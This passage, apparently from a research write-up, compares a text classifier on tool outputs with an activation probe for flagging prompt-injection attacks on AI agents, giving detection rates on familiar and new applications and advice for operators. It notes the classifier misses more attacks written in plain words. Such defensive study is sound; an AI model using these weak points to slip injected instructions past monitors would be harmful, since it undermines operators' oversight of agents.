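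Some customers may not need activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, using the same matched examples. With the threshold set on the training applications, it flagged a median of 100% of successful attacks in familiar applications, compared with 95% for the retrained probe. In new applications, it flagged 38%, compared with 82% for the probe. When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier flagged 87% and the probe 74%.

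The text classifier was weaker on attacks written in plain words, and AgentDojo's repetitive wording probably helps it on the other attacks. An operator with white-box access therefore has some reason to prefer a probe, particularly for a new product that has no traffic for setting a threshold. Without that access, a text classifier is cheaper to try first, and running it on a few weeks of the company's own harmless mail would show how many false alarms to expect.
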